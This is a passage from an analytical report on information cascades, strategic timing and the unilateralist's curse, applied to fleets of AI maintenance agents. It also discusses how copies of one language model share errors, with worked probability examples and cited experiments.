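*Strategic Delay and the Onset of Investment Cascades* (Zhang, 1997) builds a model around this difference. Each agent chooses between two investments and can act at any moment. It privately knows which investment its signal favours and how reliable that signal is. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their survey that, in equilibrium, each agent will wait only so long for another to act, and agents with more reliable signals wait less. The best-informed agent therefore moves first, and all the others immediately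 copy it.

An observer would see a long quiet spell, then a rush of agents taking the same action. The agents in the rush are all relying on one signal, though they appear to agree overwhelmingly. Followers don't wait to see what the second-best-informed agent does, because that agent is copying too. If everyone knew in advance who had the best information, there would be no quiet spell, and the rush would start as soon as that agent acted.

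Cartwright (2015), in *Strategic delay and information cascades*, showed that the rush is less general than Zhang thought and occurs only if the cost of investing is relatively extreme. At other costs, agents still delay strategically, but a cascade does not necessarily follow. The storage fleet helps show why costs matter. An agent with an unfavourable inspection and a signal precision of 0.7 would follow a leader's deletion only if the leader's precision was above 0.82. A leader with a precision of 0.8 would be better informed than the follower, but not by enough to justify the risk of a wrong deletion. The same follower would copy that leader if a wrong deletion did less harm.

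Bikhchandani and colleagues describe two other consequences of unequal information. In a 1999 model by Grenadier, two well-informed investors with good news are enough to make everyone else invest. In a 2018 model by Aghamolla, agents may choose to remain poorly informed even when information is free. If the others can see that an agent knows little, they expect to learn little by waiting for it to act, so they act earlier and the agent can learn from them.

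### When a rush is not a cascade

Agents can act alike and at about the same time even when they use all of their own evidence. Gul and Lundholm (1995) model such a case in *Endogenous Timing and the Clustering of Agents' Decisions*. Each agent knows one part of a total, has to forecast the whole total, and is penalized for taking longer. Those with the most extreme information go first. Until somebody acts, every agent infers that the others' information is less extreme than it might have been and adjusts its own forecast. The forecasts end up close together, as in a cascade, but the agents use their information efficiently.

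The result depends on agents being able to choose any number as their forecast, because each forecast then reveals exactly what its maker believes. The storage agents can choose only whether to delete, so a peer's silence gives them a much rougher idea of what it found. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, two agents in this model act close together, but in larger groups only the last two do. Zhang's explanation therefore better fits a large group that suddenly moves at once.

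Agents that choose between two actions can also learn the truth if they act slowly enough. In *Social Learning with Endogenous Timing*, Hauser, Murto and Välimäki (2023) study agents who have private signals of limited strength and can take either of two irreversible actions or wait. When such agents act in a fixed order, they can settle permanently on the wrong action. When they choose their own timing and the group is large, there are two different equilibria. In one, everybody copies the first agent to move, so decisions are fast and inaccurate. In the other, agents with the strongest signals act occasionally, and each action sets off a wave of others that either settles which action the remaining agents take or dies down and leaves them uncertain again. Almost all agents eventually choose correctly, but they may wait a long time, and those with the strongest signals gain nothing from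 being able to wait. Which equilibrium a group reaches depends on what its members expect of one another.

This result does not carry over directly to the storage fleet. Hauser and colleagues' agents have two irreversible actions available, so an agent with evidence for either has a reason to act. A storage agent with an unfavourable inspection can only refrain from acting, which reveals its evidence indirectly. *Delay and Information Aggregation in Stopping Games with Private Information*, which also has agents learn only from one another's decisions to stop, reaches a less hopeful conclusion. In its model, even when a large group collectively has enough information to make the best decision, the outcome depends partly on chance and agents act later than they should.

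### New evidence and visible results

Most of the models so far assume that agents receive their private evidence at the start and never see how anyone's decision turned out. Relaxing either assumption changes which kind of mistake is likely.

Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a 1994 model by Caplin and Leahy in which firms keep receiving private signals and can start or stop projects more than once. For a while, firms collect bad news but carry on because the others are carrying on. Then many stop at about the same time. Because the signals keep coming, firms end up knowing almost exactly what their projects are worth, and there are no lasting wrong cascades. The slow build-up of private evidence causes the sudden crash. The outcome is correct because firms can reverse course, which an agent that has deleted its volume cannot do.

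*Investment Cycles, Strategic Delay, and Self-Reversing Cascades* (Peck and Yang, 2009) models an economy in which returns rise and fall over time and agents get a new signal each period. Cascades eventually correct themselves, whether everyone is investing or nobody is. Letting agents wait within each period makes investment cascades shorter but recessions longer, the same bias towards inaction that Chamley and Gale found.

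Agents have even more reason to wait when they can see the results of others' actions. *Who goes first?* (Wagner, 2018) gives the example of Werner Forssmann, a German physician who in 1929 threaded a tube through a vein in his arm into his own heart. Doctors had tested the procedure on animals but widely believed it would kill a human. After he survived, everyone else knew it was safe. In Wagner's model, the first agent to invest likewise reveals to all the others whether investing pays.

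Suppose the storage agents could tell by the next day whether a deletion had destroyed data that somebody needed. With two agents and two days, an agent with a favourable inspection would then delete today with a probability of just 6%, compared with 36% when only the deletion itself is visible. But a day without deletions would also be much weaker evidence of an unfavourable inspection, because the other agent would almost certainly wait whatever its inspection showed. After such a day, the belief would be 0.69, still above the threshold, so both agents would still delete on the second day.

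Wagner similarly found that, in general, either agents delay or a cascade occurs, but not both. A cascade can occur if one agent is so well informed that its failure to invest at once would discourage even the most optimistic of the others. That agent either invests immediately or never does, and if it doesn't, nobody does. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe this model as producing incorrect cascades of delay, but in Wagner's terms they are cascades of inaction that begin immediately, without agents waiting for more evidence.

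If no agent has such an advantage, they all hold off and gradually become more pessimistic. When they are about equally well informed, too few of them invest. If their information is very unequal, total investment can instead be too high. A poorly informed but optimistic agent may eventually invest regardless of the true state, while better-informed agents wait and let it take the risk. The least-informed agent then bears most of the cost.

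### Experiments with people

In *The Right Choice at the Right Time*, Sgroi (2003) tested whether people wait when they should. He put two red balls and one white ball in one urn, and two white balls and one red ball in another, then secretly chose an urn at random. Each participant drew two balls from it, putting the first back before drawing the second. If both balls were the same colour, there was an 80% chance that the urn was the one with more balls of that colour. Drawing one of each colour gave no information about the urn.

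Participants were then put in groups of nine, and each had to guess the urn. Once a minute, they could write down a guess or wait, and everybody could see the guesses already made. A correct guess in the first minute earned £3.50, and the prize fell by 25 pence with each minute of delay. Someone with two balls of the same colour should guess at once, because waiting costs an average of 20 pence and brings information worth only half a penny. Someone with mixed colours should wait one minute and then go with the majority, because waiting costs 12.5 pence and brings information worth 38.5 pence.

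In the main experiment, 54 people each played four games. Sgroi found that 90% of decisions came exactly when the theory predicted, and 99% came no more than a minute late. Participants earned £16.44 on average, against £17.20 if everyone had played optimally. Herds still formed even though participants could wait, and some were wrong, because a few misleading draws among the first to guess could lead all the undecided participants to the same wrong guess.

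On two other days, Sgroi told participants the correct answer after each game. After a wrong herd, they waited even longer for the majority in the next game, though learning the previous answer should not have affected how they played. The average delay beyond the optimum rose from 0.06 minutes to 0.44 on one day and from 0.06 to 0.39 on the other. It hardly changed on days when a wrong herd occurred but participants didn't learn the answer. Two sessions are too few to say how common this is, and on the one day with enough games left to check, the average had fallen to 0.22 minutes by the last game.

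The experiment strongly supports the idea that better-informed people go first. But the choice of when to act was easy, because participants had either fairly good evidence or none, and the best decision was very clear. The experiment did not test the harder case in which everyone has equally good evidence and would prefer that someone else go first.

An experiment by Ziegelmeyer, Boun My and colleagues (2005), *Strategic Delay and Rational Imitation in the Laboratory*, came closer to the two-agent storage example. They gave pairs of people private information and let them invest whenever they liked, with a cost for waiting. Again, those with better information invested first, and the others imitated them when it made sense. But participants did not follow the exact sequence the theory predicted. The researchers' interpretation is that participants were trying to take account of the value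 of their own actions to the other person. If that is right, people partly correct for the information externality that self-interested agents ignore.

Other experiments suggest that the timing of people's decisions partly reflects bias and hesitation. Levin, Peck and Ivanov (2012) also had people choose when to invest, and attributed some of the participants' departures from the theory to systematic biases, because participants failed to appreciate subtle features of the game. In *Social and Private Learning with Endogenous Decision Timing*, people received noisy information about a new technology and chose when, if ever, to switch to it. They tended to wait too long even when they were deciding alone. Some of the delay in group experiments may therefore come from ordinary hesitation rather than a strategy of waiting to learn from others.

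The same order of moves also appeared in a simulated financial market, where prices change as people trade. Park and Sgroi, in *Herding and Contrarianism in a Financial Trading Experiment with Endogenous Timing*, collected more than 2,000 trades from people with different kinds of information. They herded less often than the theory predicted. Traders with extreme information tended to trade first, and those whose information could in theory lead them to herd waited the longest.

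### When waiting helps and when it misleads

Waiting is useful to an agent if another agent will act on independent evidence in the meantime and that action could change the waiting agent's decision. The second storage agent gains from waiting because the first one acts on its own inspection regardless. An agent whose belief is already 0.93 gains nothing from watching one peer of ordinary reliability. Even if it learned that the peer's inspection was unfavourable, its belief would fall only to 0.84, and it would still delete, a day later than if it hadn't waited.

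Silence is harder to interpret than action because its meaning depends on why the others are silent. With two agents, silence lowers the belief of an agent whose inspection was favourable from 0.70 to 0.662, just enough to stop it from deleting. If there were a 20% chance that the other agent had never started running, and it otherwise behaved as before, the belief would fall only to 0.671, and the agent should still delete.

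Misjudging how readily peers act can be much more serious in a large fleet. Suppose 99 storage agents have deleted nothing by the end of the first day, and another agent's own inspection was favourable. If that agent knows that nearly all of its peers are waiting, it should still put the probability that the rule is sound at about 0.66. If it instead assumes that any peer with favourable evidence would have deleted at once, it will count 99 unfavourable inspections and be almost certain that the rule is mistaken.

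## What irreversibility and partial visibility change

The storage agents can delete or refrain, and only deletion is final. An agent that refrains can still delete next week if it gets another turn. A fleet can therefore correct a wrong decision to refrain, with some delay, but not a wrong deletion.

### The same fleet with a reversible action

Suppose each agent archives its volume instead of deleting it. Archiving moves the data to cheaper storage, and the agent can bring it back the next morning. Each day in the archive is worth 1 if the rule is sound and −2 if it is mistaken. All hundred agents choose at the same time every morning, and each can see what the others chose the day before.

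On the first morning, every agent with a favourable inspection archives its volume, and the others leave theirs alone. Agents with favourable inspections have no reason to wait, because archiving is worth 0.10 to them and can be undone. Each choice therefore reveals the result of an inspection. By the second morning, about 70 volumes are in the archive if the rule is sound, or about 30 if it is mistaken, and agents that act on this count will be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. When the action was final and the agents had two days to choose, there was a 73% chance that nobody would act on the first day even if the rule was sound.

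Reversibility also limits the damage when new evidence breaks a wrong cascade, because agents that have archived their volumes can restore them the next day.

But being able to revise a choice helps little if agents learn little from the first choices. Suppose the agents take turns deciding whether to archive, and the first one refrains. The other 99 then refrain whatever they find. When the first agent gets a second turn, it learns nothing from the 99 refusals, so its belief is still 0.30. The whole fleet can stay wrong indefinitely, even though any agent could change its choice without penalty.

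Bikhchandani and colleagues give a similar example in which agents act repeatedly but see only those ahead of them in line. The first agent never learns anything new and never changes its choice, so neither does the second or anyone after it. Learning works better when agents who watch others are also watched by them. In some models of very large networks where agents watch each other and everyone acts in every period, all agents end up choosing correctly. Learning can fail if everyone watches a small group, called a royal family, that does not watch them back.

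### Logs that show only deletions

The storage log records refusals as well as deletions, but many real logs record only deletions. An agent that inspects a volume and decides not to delete it may leave no trace. How to interpret the visible deletions then depends on how many agents inspected the volume.

Suppose an agent can see two deletions and nothing else. The table gives the public belief that the rule is sound in three situations that would look the same to that agent.

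| What actually happened | Public belief |
|---|---|
| Two agents looked, and both deleted | 0.84 |
| Twenty agents looked in turn, each seeing every earlier decision, and two deleted | 0.30 |
| Twenty agents looked without seeing one another's decisions, and two deleted | About 1 in 770,000 |

In the last case, there are 18 unfavourable inspections against two favourable ones. In the middle case, the only possible order is a deletion, a refusal, a deletion, a refusal and then 16 more refusals. The first four actions cancel out, the fifth agent's refusal reveals one unfavourable inspection, and the other 15 refusals are a cascade. So the agent needs to know both how many others looked and what they could see.

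*Aggregate information cascades* (Guarino, Harmgart and Huck, 2011) analyses agents that act in a random order, don't know their own position in it, and see only how many others have taken the visible action. Cascades form on that action but never on the invisible one, refraining. If an empty record made every agent refrain whatever its evidence, the first agent would refrain too, because it can't tell that it is first. Nobody would ever act, so an empty record would carry no information, and an agent with favourable evidence should therefore act.

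This argument depends on agents not knowing their position. Bikhchandani and colleagues report that in a 2013 model by Herrera and Hörner, agents have some idea of how late they are, and cascades can form on either acting or declining. An agent that knows it is probably late and sees few others acting infers that many looked and declined.

Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck (2024) tested the theory on people in *Social learning with partial and aggregate information*. Participants' signals were correct with probability 0.7, as in the storage example, but the stakes were equal, so a participant should act when their belief exceeds 1/2. The table shows what the theory implies for someone who sees two others act.

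| Group size | Belief with a favourable signal | Belief with an unfavourable signal | Visible actions needed to start a cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 4 |
| 19 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 7 |

Unlike in the original storage example, followers also add some evidence here, because a higher count of actions makes it less likely that many people looked and declined. In a group of ten, someone with an unfavourable signal should have a belief of 0.61 after seeing four actions and 0.93 after seeing nine.

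The experiment had 195 participants, who said what they would do for every possible count and signal. In theory, they should always have acted when they saw no actions and had a favourable signal. They did so 71% of the time in groups of three, 46% in groups of ten and 41% in groups of 19. This mistake barely reduced their expected payoff in the larger groups, where the correct belief was barely above 1/2. But they also acted too rarely when enough others had acted to start a cascade. Cavatorta and colleagues therefore advise caution about using the theory to decide which action to make visible.

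The storage fleet would hesitate even if its agents reasoned perfectly, because its threshold is higher. Suppose its log shows only the number of deletions and no agent knows its place in the order. If every agent with a favourable inspection deleted on seeing an empty log, an empty log would be evidence against deleting and would lower the agent's belief to about 0.50, below the threshold. If none of them did, an empty log would mean nothing, and the agent should delete. In equilibrium, an agent with a favourable inspection and an empty log deletes with a probability of about 0.8%. This is not a cascade, since inspections still affect what agents do. Yet if the rule is sound, there is a 56% chance that none of the hundred agents deletes, compared with a 38% chance that they wrongly settle on refraining when the log shows everything.

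An agent that knows how many others took each action can still go wrong by following the majority. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model by Callander and Hörner in which some people are much better informed than others. Suppose two people chose one restaurant and one chose the other, and exactly one of the three is a local who knows which is better. If the local had gone first, the two tourists would have copied that choice and all three would agree. The person who chose differently is therefore more likely to be the local, and a newcomer should follow the minority.

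### When outcomes correct a herd

Agents may also see how earlier actions turned out. Cao, Han and Hirshleifer (2011) found in *Taking the road less traveled by* that people can converge on poor choices even when they learn the payoffs of everyone before them.

Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example with two actions. Action A pays either 1 or −1, action B pays either 2 or −2, and all four combinations are equally likely. Once someone takes an action, everyone knows what it pays. Suppose someone tries A, for reasons unrelated to B, and gets 1. If q is the probability that B is good, B has an expected payoff of 4q − 2, so the next person should try B only if q is above 3/4. If signals are right 70% of the time, one favourable signal about B raises q only to 0.7. The next person therefore chooses A, as does everyone after them, even if B would have paid twice as much.

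If A's payoff had been −1, the next person would have tried B whenever q was above 1/4, which would have been true even with an unfavourable signal. Seeing outcomes can therefore end a herd on an action that goes badly, but a herd on an adequate action may persist because nobody learns the alternative's payoff.

Refraining works like the adequate action in the storage example. Its payoff is always 0, so its outcome doesn't show whether deleting would have been safe. Cao and Hirshleifer (2002), in an earlier paper also called *Taking the Road Less Traveled*, describe the same problem with two projects, one with a known payoff and one with an uncertain payoff. If the first person chooses the known project, everyone does, and nobody learns about the other. If the first person tries the uncertain one, everyone after them chooses correctly.

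If the storage agents act in their original fixed order and all of them immediately see whether a deletion destroyed needed data, a mistaken rule has a 30% chance of costing the fleet one volume and never costs it more. Without visible outcomes, the fleet loses about 12 of its hundred volumes on average. But if the rule is sound, the first agent still refrains 30% of the time and all the others follow, so visible outcomes reduce the chance of a wrong herd on refraining only from 38% to 30%.

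Outcomes are less informative when luck affects them. Cao and Hirshleifer show that a run of bad results can then break a herd without any outside news, but a wrong herd can last forever, even after people have tried both options many times. In one of their examples, people may settle on a project that succeeds 70% of the time and never discover that the other succeeds 80%.

Many outcomes also become visible too late for the next agents to learn from them. A missing backup may go unnoticed until somebody tries to restore the data. If the result of a deletion becomes visible only after ten agents have acted, a wrong cascade that begins with the first two can destroy ten volumes. If the result appears only after the whole fleet has finished, the fleet loses as much as it would if outcomes were invisible.

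It is easy to mistake a lack of complaints for success. Suppose an agent follows a rule and deletes one volume. If the rule is wrong, a yearly job will need that volume on some unknown date. Three months without a complaint multiply the odds that the rule is sound by only 1/0.75, or 1.33, while one favourable inspection multiplies them by 2.33.

Delaying news of results can improve decisions on average, though. In another of Cao and Hirshleifer's examples, a slightly better than expected result from one project is enough to make the next person choose that project, whatever their own signal about the other. If the result arrives one turn later, that person first acts on their own signal and so reveals it. Delay is unlikely to help much when the news is that a deletion destroyed something.

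### One action that any agent can take

So far, each storage agent has controlled its own volume. Now suppose that five agents can all delete the same shared volume, and that one deletion is enough. They cannot see one another's decisions, and each deletes if its own inspection is favourable. If the rule is mistaken, the volume survives only if all five inspections are correct. The probability of a wrong deletion is therefore

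1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%,

compared with 30% for an agent acting alone.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It can arise even when everyone wants what is best for the group, makes an honest estimate and copies no one, because the most optimistic estimate decides what happens. That estimate tends to become more mistaken as the group grows. One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who introduced a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, which many others could have done but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

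The curse is worse when the action is irreversible. If others can undo it, the group may only waste effort on repairs, or on a contest between members who repeat the action and members who undo it. Bostrom and colleagues also describe the opposite case, where any one member can block an action. If all five storage agents had to agree, they would almost never delete the volume wrongly, but they would delete it only 17% of the time when the rule was sound.

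Agents can reduce the problem without communicating if they take it into account when deciding. A storage agent's choice to delete matters only if the other four leave the volume alone. If those four would have deleted it after a favourable inspection, their restraint means that all four inspections were unfavourable. The agent's belief is then just 0.07, even after a favourable inspection of its own, so it should refrain. But if all five refrain whatever they find, an agent can't infer anything about the others' inspections from their restraint, and its belief after a favourable inspection returns to 0.70. In equilibrium, each agent with a favourable inspection deletes with a probability of about 9%.

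The following table counts the payoff from the shared volume once, whichever agent deletes it.

| How the five agents decide | Deleted if the rule is sound | Deleted if it is mistaken | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own inspection | 99.8% | 83% | −0.33 |
| Each allows for the others' restraint | 28% | 13% | 0.01 |
| One agent decides for all | 70% | 30% | 0.05 |
| All five must agree | 17% | 0.2% | 0.08 |

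Bostrom and colleagues likewise find that careful agents should demand stronger evidence as the group grows. In a version of their model with normally distributed values and errors, a lone agent should act on any positive estimate. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 standard deviations, and with four, only if it is above 1. A LessWrong post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, similarly argues that the curse is not a flaw of collective action in general, because agents who understand their own fallibility act more cautiously. The table supports this, but five careful agents still do slightly worse than one agent deciding alone, because they can't coordinate.

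Herding can help here. If the five agents take turns and can see refusals, the first decides from its own inspection, and if it refrains, the others do too. This lowers the chance of a wrong deletion from 83% to 30%. A log that shows only deletions doesn't offer this protection, because its first entry appears after the volume is gone.

### Deletions, payments and deployments

The three kinds of action differ in ways that determine which of these results apply.

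| | Deletions | Payments | Deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Depends on a backup or a grace period | Often possible for card payments, rarely for transfers on a public blockchain | Usually possible for code, but not for messages sent or data overwritten |
| What peers can see | Often the deletion, seldom a decision not to delete | All transfers on a public ledger, few at a private bank | New versions, but not always the releases that someone held back |
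| When mistakes appear | When somebody needs the data, perhaps months later | Within minutes or after weeks, for instance when an invoice proves false | Crashes within minutes, subtle faults much later |
| Effect on others' payoffs | Small for separate volumes, large for a shared one | Large if payments move a price or drain a shared budget | Often large, because services depend on one another |

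The original storage model best fits deletions of separate volumes. It also fits payments of false invoices fairly well, since each payment is costly to recover and the fraud may be discovered only after many agents have paid. Deployments are easier to correct if a fault appears before the next agent acts and somebody can restore the previous version. A deployment that silently corrupts data is closer to a deletion. If several agents can release code to the same live service, the unilateralist's curse applies, because one mistaken release affects everyone.

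### Where the basic model stops applying

In the storage example, other agents' deletions affect an agent's beliefs but not its payoff. In real deployments, other agents' actions often affect its payoff too. If services work better when they all run the same version of a program, an agent has a reason to match its peers even if it learns nothing from them. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that when the stakes are equal, even a tiny benefit from matching makes the second agent copy the first regardless of its own signal, and everyone else follows. More evidence about which version is better may not end the herding if an agent would be worse off switching alone.

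Congestion has the opposite effect. Agents may all prefer the same server but get slower service as more of them use it. The survey describes a 2014 model by Eyster and colleagues in which an option's payoff falls with the number of agents who have already chosen it. Early cascades then break as the popular option becomes crowded. If the right choice is worth 1 and each earlier user reduces the payoff by 0.1, agents eventually alternate between the two options once the better one is about ten users ahead. They are then in a cascade, because they ignore their private signals, but they do not herd.

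Prices that respond to trading can prevent cascades. Suppose an asset will be worth 1 if some claim is true and 0 if it is false. Two purchases have each revealed a favourable signal, so the public belief in the claim is 0.84. The next trader has an unfavourable signal, which lowers their own belief to 0.70. If the price is still 0.50, the trader buys anyway, and a cascade begins. If the price has risen to 0.84, the trader sells and so reveals the unfavourable signal. Avery and Zemsky proved in 1998 that no cascade forms in a basic market of this kind, provided that some people trade for reasons unrelated to information. Without them, nobody would trade with someone better informed.

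The protection is incomplete. Bikhchandani and colleagues report that trading costs can cause a cascade in which informed traders stop trading because their information is worth less than the cost. Cascades of buying or selling can also occur if an asset is hard to resell and people value it differently. Shares in an initial public offering sell at a fixed price, so early demand can still start a cascade. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* adds that market-wide effects depend on how varied the agents are and how closely their systems are connected, neither of which the basic model includes.

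Most payments involve no market price. The amount on a false invoice does not rise as more agents pay it, so an agent that takes its peers' payments as evidence faces no rising price that would discourage it from paying too.

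## What changes when the agents share a training origin

The calculations so far assume that, given the state of the rule, different agents' inspections go wrong independently, which is doubtful for copies of one model. Suppose instead that a second agent's inspection repeats the first agent's result, right or wrong, with probability c, and is otherwise independent. Each agent is still correct 70% of the time, and c equals the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the agents always err together.

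### What a peer's agreement is worth

Take an agent with a favourable inspection that sees one earlier deletion. If the rule is sound, the peer's inspection agrees with its own with probability c + 0.7(1 − c). If the rule is mistaken, that probability is c + 0.3(1 − c). So

odds that the rule is sound = 7/3 × [c + 0.7(1 − c)] ÷ [c + 0.3(1 − c)].

An independent peer's deletion multiplies the odds by 2.33. If c is 0.7, it multiplies them by only 0.91/0.79, or 1.15.

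| Error correlation c | Belief that the rule is sound | Expected payoff from deleting | Value of a conclusive check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

If c is 0.7 and the agent wrongly assumes independence, it estimates the expected value of deleting at 0.53, when the true figure is 0.19. It would delete in either case, but the mistake also makes it undervalue further checks. It values a conclusive check at 0.31, when the true figure is 0.54.

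A shared training origin doesn't weaken disagreement as evidence. If the agent's own inspection is unfavourable and its peer deleted, the peer's inspection can't have been a repeat, so it counts as independent evidence and the agent's belief returns to 0.50, as before. Disagreements do become rarer, falling from 42% of pairs to 13% when c is 0.7. An agent whose peers are copies of itself should therefore give less weight to their agreement, but the same weight to their disagreement.

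### A fleet of a hundred copies

With more than two agents, the result depends on how their errors are linked. The simplest assumption is that, with probability c, all hundred inspections share one reading, and otherwise they are independent. The errors of any two agents then have correlation c.

If the agents act in the original fixed order, each one's best choice after any given log is the same as before, although the fleet's results change. An agent whose inspection conflicts with what can be inferred from the log knows that the inspections are independent, so the earlier calculations apply to it.

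| | c = 0 | c = 0.7 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late agent wrongly refrains if the rule is sound | 38% | 32% | 30% |
| Late agent wrongly deletes if the rule is mistaken | 11% | 24% | 30% |
| Average payoff of a late agent that reads the log | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Average payoff from pooling all hundred inspections | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Wrong deletions more than double, because a second deletion is no longer much of a safeguard. Wrong refusals become slightly less common. As c rises, the fleet behaves more like a single agent, which is wrong 30% of the time in either state.

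Pooling also loses most of its value, and the pooled results become harder to interpret. If c is 0.7 and all hundred inspections are favourable, the correct belief is 0.70, the same as after one inspection, because a single reading almost certainly determined them all. If 60 are favourable and 40 are not, the inspections must be independent and the rule is almost certainly sound. An agent that assumed independence would be almost certain that the rule is sound in both cases. If the errors were less strongly linked, the effect would be weaker, but unanimity among copies would still partly reflect their shared origin.

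### Counting the same evidence twice

Agents can overcount evidence even when their inspections are independent, because later actions already reflect earlier ones. *Naïve herding in rich-information settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010) studied what happens if people believe each earlier action reflects only the private information of the person who took it.

Suppose the storage agents publish their exact beliefs, so no ordinary cascade can form. Each favourable inspection counts as +1 and each unfavourable one as −1. A careful agent adds its own result to the last published total, which already includes all earlier results, while a naive agent adds its own result to the sum of all the published totals.

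If the first two inspections are unfavourable and the next eight are favourable, the correct total is +6, which corresponds to a belief of 0.99 that the rule is sound. The naive agents instead publish −1, −2, −2, −4, −8 and so on, down to −256 at the tenth agent. That total counts the first agent's inspection 256 times, and it leaves the tenth agent virtually certain that the rule is mistaken.

Eyster and Rabin show that naive people can herd on the wrong action even in settings with so much information that rational people never would. Naive people become fully confident even when they are wrong, so observing others can leave them worse off on average. A naive herd also wouldn't respond to a weak public signal that could break a rational cascade.

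To avoid counting the same evidence twice, an agent sometimes has to subtract a predecessor's total. Suppose one agent publishes its total, then two more read it and publish theirs simultaneously. Both later totals include the first agent's inspection, so a fourth agent should add them together and subtract the first total. Eyster and Rabin (2013), in *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful*, call this anti-imitation and show that rational agents must do it in most arrangements other than a single line. Shared training also influences every copy's total, but its contribution is never published, so later agents have no figure to subtract.

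Some people get even the simple case wrong. In *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, Rabin, Eyster and Weizsäcker gave each participant a private number and asked for the sum of everyone's numbers so far. Participants answered one at a time and saw all the earlier answers, so they only had to add their own number to the latest one. About 75% did. The other 25% ignored the overlap between earlier answers and so imitated too much, which made the group's answers somewhat worse.

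### Measuring how often models err together

The measured error correlation between real models depends partly on what researchers count. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison. It covers the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. The researchers measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Models matched 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random guessing among the wrong answers would give 13%, and 60% on the second, where it would give 33%.

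Models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, gave the same wrong answer more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Some of this may come from questions whose official answer is wrong, since good models would give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong.

This measure doesn't show how often two models are wrong at the same time, which is what matters for the storage fleet. An agent there can be wrong in only one way, so any two mistaken agents make the same mistake. A second test by Kim and colleagues comes closer to measuring this. They simulated up to 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the best quarter of applicants for interview. If the employers' choices had been independent, about 0.3% of applicants would have been rejected by all 20. In the simulation, about 20% were, although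 this includes people whom every employer was right to reject.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much agents' errors coincide. Ten agents running Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, answered questions with two possible answers and traded on them in a simulated market. The correlation between two agents' errors was 0.70. Adding agents made no clear difference to the market's accuracy, which stayed between 66% and 70% for groups of five to 40. A single agent scored 70%.

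They summarize such correlations with the effective number of independent agents. If N agents are equally reliable and every pair has error correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N times the variance of one agent's error. For N_eff independent agents, it would be 1/N_eff times that variance. Setting the two equal gives

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Ten agents with a correlation of ρ = 0.70 are worth about 1.4 independent ones. A hundred are worth 1.42, and adding more can never raise the figure above 1/ρ, or 1.43.

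The formula describes how reliable an average is over many cases, not how strong the evidence is in any one case. In the storage fleet with c = 0.7, the effective number is 1.42 whatever the inspections show. But a hundred favourable inspections provide exactly as much evidence as one, while a 60 to 40 split in favour provides as much as 20 independent favourable inspections. An agent that used 1.42 in Bayes' rule would be too confident in the first case and far too cautious in the second.

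Training seems to account for much of the correlation. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same model before and after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the kinds of answers evaluators preferred. For Tulu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version. The researchers attribute the increase to preference training concentrating a model's answers on the one evaluators would like best, so that separate runs more often give the same answer.

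Pairs of different models had a correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.68 for copies of the same model. At these correlations, ten agents running different models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent agents, and ten copies of one model to about 1.4. More random sampling also lowered the correlation, but the agents became less accurate at the most random setting.

These figures may overstate the correlation in the storage fleet. Begin and colleagues gave every agent the same question, so the correlation between copies largely reflects how consistently a model repeats its answers. Maintenance agents look at different volumes, and differences between the files would make some of their errors independent. Most of the models tested were small, and the questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, which models may share because they learned from the same texts. A value of 0.7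 for c is therefore best treated as a plausible high case.

### Evidence from larger models

Results for larger models are similar, though each study has complications. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models came from three different companies, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference.

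Spiro concludes that the models function almost as a single forecaster. But the error here is the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so part of the correlation comes from the events themselves. If two careful forecasters independently put the chance of an event at 80% and it doesn't happen, both have an error of 0.8, though neither has necessarily made a mistake.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* by looking at actions. Seven models each chose how to trade in 64 scenarios. The researchers removed the part of each model's behaviour that responded to the gap between price and true value, then measured how strongly the remaining parts were correlated. Correlations were higher between more capable models, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. Averaging over such models, however many, could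 remove only about half of a single model's variance. Seven models make 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence that correlation rises with capability is weaker than the study's significance tests suggest.

Running a model again can help with errors caused by the randomness of a particular run, but not with errors caused by the training data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes between the two. If a storage agent's 30% error rate came entirely from chance within each run, five runs would all be wrong only 0.2% of the time, but if it came entirely from gaps in the training data, all five would be wrong 30% of the time.

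The proof uses a rare kind of case that the training data may lack altogether. If a training set is just large enough to include one example on average, there is still a 37% chance that it includes none, and every model trained on it may then fail on such cases. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4.6 times as much data. Volumes that a service uses only once a year could easily be such a case.

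### Likeness and waiting

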